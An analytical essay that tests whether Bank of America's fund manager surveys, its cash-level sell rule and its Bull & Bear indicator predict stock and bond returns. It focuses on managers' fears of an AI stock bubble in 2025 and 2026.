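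In January 2023, by contrast, fund managers were far too pessimistic. A net 39% were underweight US shares, the most since 2005, and on average they expected the S&P 500 to end the year at 3,900 (Taylor, 2023, *Fund managers' recession fears are 'a lot less bearish'*). It ended the year at about 4,770. In November 2022, 77% had expected a recession within a year, and none came. Their long-term forecasts that month were also too low. They expected returns that would take the index to 5,321 in 2027 (BofA, 2022), and it had passed that level by February 2025.

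In March 2025, respondents agreed more strongly on the biggest tail risk than at any time since April 2020, but only 2% of them, three or four people, named an AI bubble. By then the S&P 500 had already fallen 8% from its peak, and managers had cut their net overweight in equities from 35% to 6%. McKenna (2025) observed in *Growth expectations have plummeted* that such surveys may explain past selling better than they predict where the market is heading.

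As the managers had feared, the trade war escalated in April and shares fell further. But the recession did not come, and by June the S&P 500 was up about 2% for the year, according to CIO's *Asset Managers See Global Equities as Best Short-Term Asset*. Managers who sold in March and waited for the recession missed the recovery. The bank's strategists also made their contrarian call too early, seeing signs in March that most of the fall was over.

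### The cash rule

Bank of America has turned the contrarian idea into a trading rule based on how much cash fund managers hold:

1. Respondents report cash as a share of the assets they manage, and the bank calculates the average.
2. An average of 4.0% or less is a signal to sell global shares, and an average of 5.0% or more is a signal to buy them. Anything in between is neutral.
3. The signal lasts until the average leaves that range. A sell signal that began on 17 December 2024, for instance, ended in March 2025, when cash rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

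That signal worked well. The S&P 500 fell 9%, the Nasdaq 14% and the Magnificent Seven 20% while it was in effect. But the bank has published several versions of its longer track record.

| Published | Cases | Later change in shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11 signals since 2011 | average of −2.5% over one month and −0.8% over three |
| November 2025 | 20 cases since 2002 | fell over one to three months |
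| May 2026 | 24 signals since 2011 | median of −1% over four weeks; worst −29%, best +4% |

The first row comes from BNN Bloomberg (2024) and the last from Hartnett and Shelekhin. For November 2025, Lichtenberg writes that shares fell on "every occasion" after cash had been so low. Jones specifies that the 20 cases were those with cash at 3.7% or less, a stricter test than the rule's 4.0%. The two later counts cover different periods, cash levels and horizons, so both could be correct. But "every occasion" may be a misreading of an average. According to another BNN Bloomberg (2024) story, shares lost 2.4% "every time", which can only be an average. In any case, the S&P 500 rose almost 3% in the four weeks after the November 2025 results.

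The number of signals also grew suspiciously fast. In December 2024 the bank counted 12 earlier signals since 2011, according to interactive investor's *Record demand for US shares triggers ‘sell’ signal*. Cash fell below the threshold that month and again in the summer of 2025 and in May 2026, which should have brought the total to about 15, not 24. The bank may have started to count every month in which cash stayed low. If so, many of the 24 cases belong to the same few episodes and provide less evidence than 24 separate ones would.

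Global shares had a median loss of 1% in the four weeks after a sell signal. US shares returned an average of 8.1% a year from 1997 to 2011, or about 0.6% every four weeks, so the result after a sell signal was about 1.6 percentage points worse than that average. The comparison is rough because it uses a median for global shares and an average for US shares.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, four-week returns have one of about 20 / √13 ≈ 5.5%. The standard error of a median of 24 independent cases is then roughly

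1.25 × 5.5% / √24 ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

The gap is 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With 15 separate cases, the evidence is even weaker.

One event accounts for almost all of the average loss in the October 2024 record. The eleven signals average −2.5%, which adds up to −27.5%, and the worst case alone was −29%, so the other ten average slightly above zero. The worst case almost certainly followed the signal of February 2020, when cash stood at 4.0% and the pandemic was about to close much of the world economy. Managers' low cash did not cause the pandemic, though fully invested managers may have made the crash worse by selling in a hurry.

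The rule also missed most large falls. Of the 16 that the bank lists between 1998 and early 2025, only five began when managers held 4.0% or less in cash. The closest precedent for the fear about AI is the dot-com bubble, which burst in March 2000. Managers held 6.6% in cash at the start of that 49% fall, and 5.0% in January 2022, when another large fall began. Under today's thresholds, both levels were signals to buy.

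Those thresholds have changed over time. Kenway reports in *'Buy signal' as managers raise cash to highest level in 14 years* that the bank treated cash above 4.5% as a buy signal in February 2016, and Langston describes the same level in October 2017. A rule's record looks better if its makers can change the thresholds after seeing the results.

Extreme fear has been a more useful signal than confidence. The February 2016 survey closed on the day the market reached its low. In September 2022 a record net 52% of managers were underweight equities, according to BofA (2022), and the S&P 500 reached its low on 12 October. The bank's Bull & Bear Indicator, a broader gauge from 0 to 10 that also uses flows of money into funds, gave a buy signal in March 2020, within days of the low. After 17 such signals, the median three-month return on global shares was 6.6%, according to The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*,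 compared with the usual return of about 2%.

The same indicator has been less reliable near the top of the market. After 17 sell signals since 2002, global shares fell by an average of 2% to 3% over two to three months, according to *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026). But Yahoo Finance's *Investing Pros Feel Good About Stocks These Days* (2025) notes that no prolonged slump followed two signals earlier in 2025. The indicator gave another sell signal that December, when it reached 8.5, according to Edwards (2025) in *The bulls are too bullish*.

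许 reports that both gauges were at "sell" in August 2026, with cash at 3.5% and the Bull & Bear Indicator at 9.3. Technology shares then kept rising until October, well beyond the four-week period the bank had used to measure its cash rule. After the shares fell that autumn, cash was still only 3.6%, so the rule's signal remained "sell" even though managers had become much more worried about AI. Managers were still overweight technology shares in November, and the bank noted that the best times to buy them had come when managers were underweight, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*.

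### What research on investor surveys has found

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, by Greenwood and Shleifer (published in 2014), is the best-known study of whether investors' expectations predict returns. It compared six surveys from various periods between 1963 and 2011, covering individual investors, consumers, company finance chiefs and investment newsletters.

Respondents to the Gallup poll tended to expect higher returns after share prices had risen. A 20% rise over a year was associated with an increase of about 2.1 percentage points in the return they expected for the next year. But when the expected return was one percentage point higher, the actual return over the next 12 months, in excess of a safe interest rate, was about two points lower (a coefficient of −1.99). If respondents had been right on average, the coefficient would have been +1.

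This supports the contrarian view only weakly. The six surveys explained between 2% and 34% of the variation in one-year returns, and the study is about the returns people expected rather than what they feared most. Fund managers may also behave differently from the public.

Later work suggests that professional investors do expect lower returns when shares are expensive. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), in *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios*, collected the published long-term forecasts of 22 large asset managers with more than $40 trillion under management in 2021. When share prices rose by 10% relative to companies' average earnings over the past ten years, the managers lowered the extra return they expected from shares by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Historically, actual returns over the decade after such rises had fallen by about as much. Couts, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025),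 in *Institutional Investors' Subjective Risk Premia*, found the same pattern in forecasts from 1987 to 2022. Professionals expected higher returns from shares in bad times, mostly because they thought investors would earn more for taking the same risk.

One academic study, described in Renevier (2025), *When fund managers whisper, listen up*, tested Bank of America's survey using answers to a question about whether shares were undervalued or overvalued. When more managers called shares undervalued, returns over the next three years were about 2% a year higher. The answers did little to predict returns over the next 12 months. Renevier does not explain how large a change in the answers corresponds to the extra 2%, so the effect is hard to judge.

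Bank of America dropped the exact question from the survey in 2017, according to Renevier, though it still asks about valuation in some form. In August 2025, a record 91% of respondents called US shares overvalued, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Says Record Number of Investors See Stocks Overvalued* (2025).

Of the AI questions, "Do you think that AI stocks are in a bubble?" is closest to the one the researchers tested. If their finding applies here, the 54% who answered yes in October 2025 gave useful information about returns up to the autumn of 2028, but probably not much about 2026. The tail-risk question is a poorer match because its answers also depend on wars and inflation.

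### Whether a shared fear is already in the price

There is a general reason to doubt that a well-known worry can predict a fall. Suppose that a share will be worth $100 if AI succeeds and $60 if a bubble bursts, and that investors see a 10% chance of a burst. Leaving aside interest and any reward for risk, they will pay

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $60 = $96.

If investors come to see a 20% chance, the price drops to $92 as the fear spreads, and someone who buys afterwards pays a fair price. The survey would help that buyer only if investors were too frightened or not frightened enough.

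This argument assumes that investors act on their fears, but fund managers often don't. In early 2017, more of them called shares overvalued than at any time since 2000, yet they kept their equity holdings high, according to The Irish Times' *Buy high, say fund managers in new survey*. Morningstar's *Fund managers hold record low in cash as sentiment hits four-year high* reports that in December 2025, a month after fear of an AI bubble had peaked, they were more optimistic about the economy than at any time since August 2021.

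Part of the reason is that many managers are not free to leave the market. Clients who hire a manager to invest in large American companies expect the portfolio to hold those shares, and holding more than 5% in cash is unusual, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *What do the pros REALLY think about the market?*. Dahlquist and Ibert found that when managers changed their expectations, they moved money between shares and bonds less than a fifth as much as a standard model predicts. Funds with looser rules responded more.

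Selling early is also expensive. A manager who sold shares in June 2020 because they seemed overvalued would have waited 18 months for a large fall, and few clients are that patient. Most managers therefore keep their shares, so the price may not reflect their fear.

The argument that share prices already reflect managers' fears applies better to some AI warnings than to others. In November 2025 managers warned of an AI bubble while buying more shares, so much of their fear may not have affected prices. In February and November 2026 they cut their holdings of technology shares, so their fear probably affected prices more.

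### AI shares and bonds after each warning

The Nasdaq Composite, which is heavily weighted toward AI companies, was at about 22,500 when the October 2025 results were released and about 22,400 when the November results came out. It was again near 22,500 in mid-February 2026, when an AI bubble was the top concern in both of the bank's surveys. AI shares as a group therefore ended those four months about where they began.

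The index then rose to a record of about 27,600 in October 2026. An investor who sold after any of those three surveys would have missed a gain of about 23%. On 4 December, after the autumn fall, the index closed at 24,187, still 7% to 8% higher than after each survey.

The warning of June 2026, when 28% of managers named an AI bubble, came closer to the fall. Share prices peaked about four months later, and about three months after the July survey, in which 45% named one. But managers grew less worried as the peak approached. By October only 23% named an AI bubble, and their net overweight in technology had reached 37%. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost more than 5% that month. In November the AI bubble returned to first place. The October survey recorded managers' mood accurately but was badly wrong as a forecast of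 the next few weeks. A contrarian would have treated the 37% overweight as a reason to sell.

Bondholders' worries have a slightly better record, though most of the damage that followed was modest. After the autumn of 2025, spreads on the hyperscalers' bonds kept widening and reached a three-year high in February, so their owners did worse than holders of government bonds of similar maturity. After the credit investors' warning that month, spreads in the wider market narrowed again, but S&P downgraded Oracle in July and lenders later demanded more from even the strongest hyperscalers.

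Total returns on hyperscalers' bonds would be a misleading test of a warning about AI, and the spread between their yields and government bond yields is a better one. Government yields rose to two-decade highs in the autumn of 2026, which lowered the price of long-dated bonds whether or not the borrower had anything to do with AI. If government yields rise by half a percentage point, a bond with a duration of eight loses about 4%, twice the loss from a 0.25-point widening in its spread.

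Even a perfect match between AI warnings and later falls would prove little so far. The periods that followed the October and November 2025 surveys share more than 90% of their days, so they amount to almost one case. Falls are also common enough to make many warnings look good. Sixteen large falls in the S&P 500 in less than 27 years is about 0.6 a year. If they came at random, the chance of at least one starting within a year of any given date would be

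1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45%.

A warning issued on a random day would therefore seem to come true within a year almost half the time. The chance is probably higher for AI shares, because the Nasdaq is more volatile than the S&P 500.

The result also depends on the date chosen. In early October 2026, the Nasdaq was 23% higher than when the managers had feared a bubble a year before. Two months later the gain was only 7% or 8%, and a further fall of about 7% would return the index to its November 2025 level. Bank of America's tail-risk question doesn't set a deadline or define a bubble, so rising prices can never quite prove the worried managers wrong, while a large enough fall at any time will seem to prove them right.
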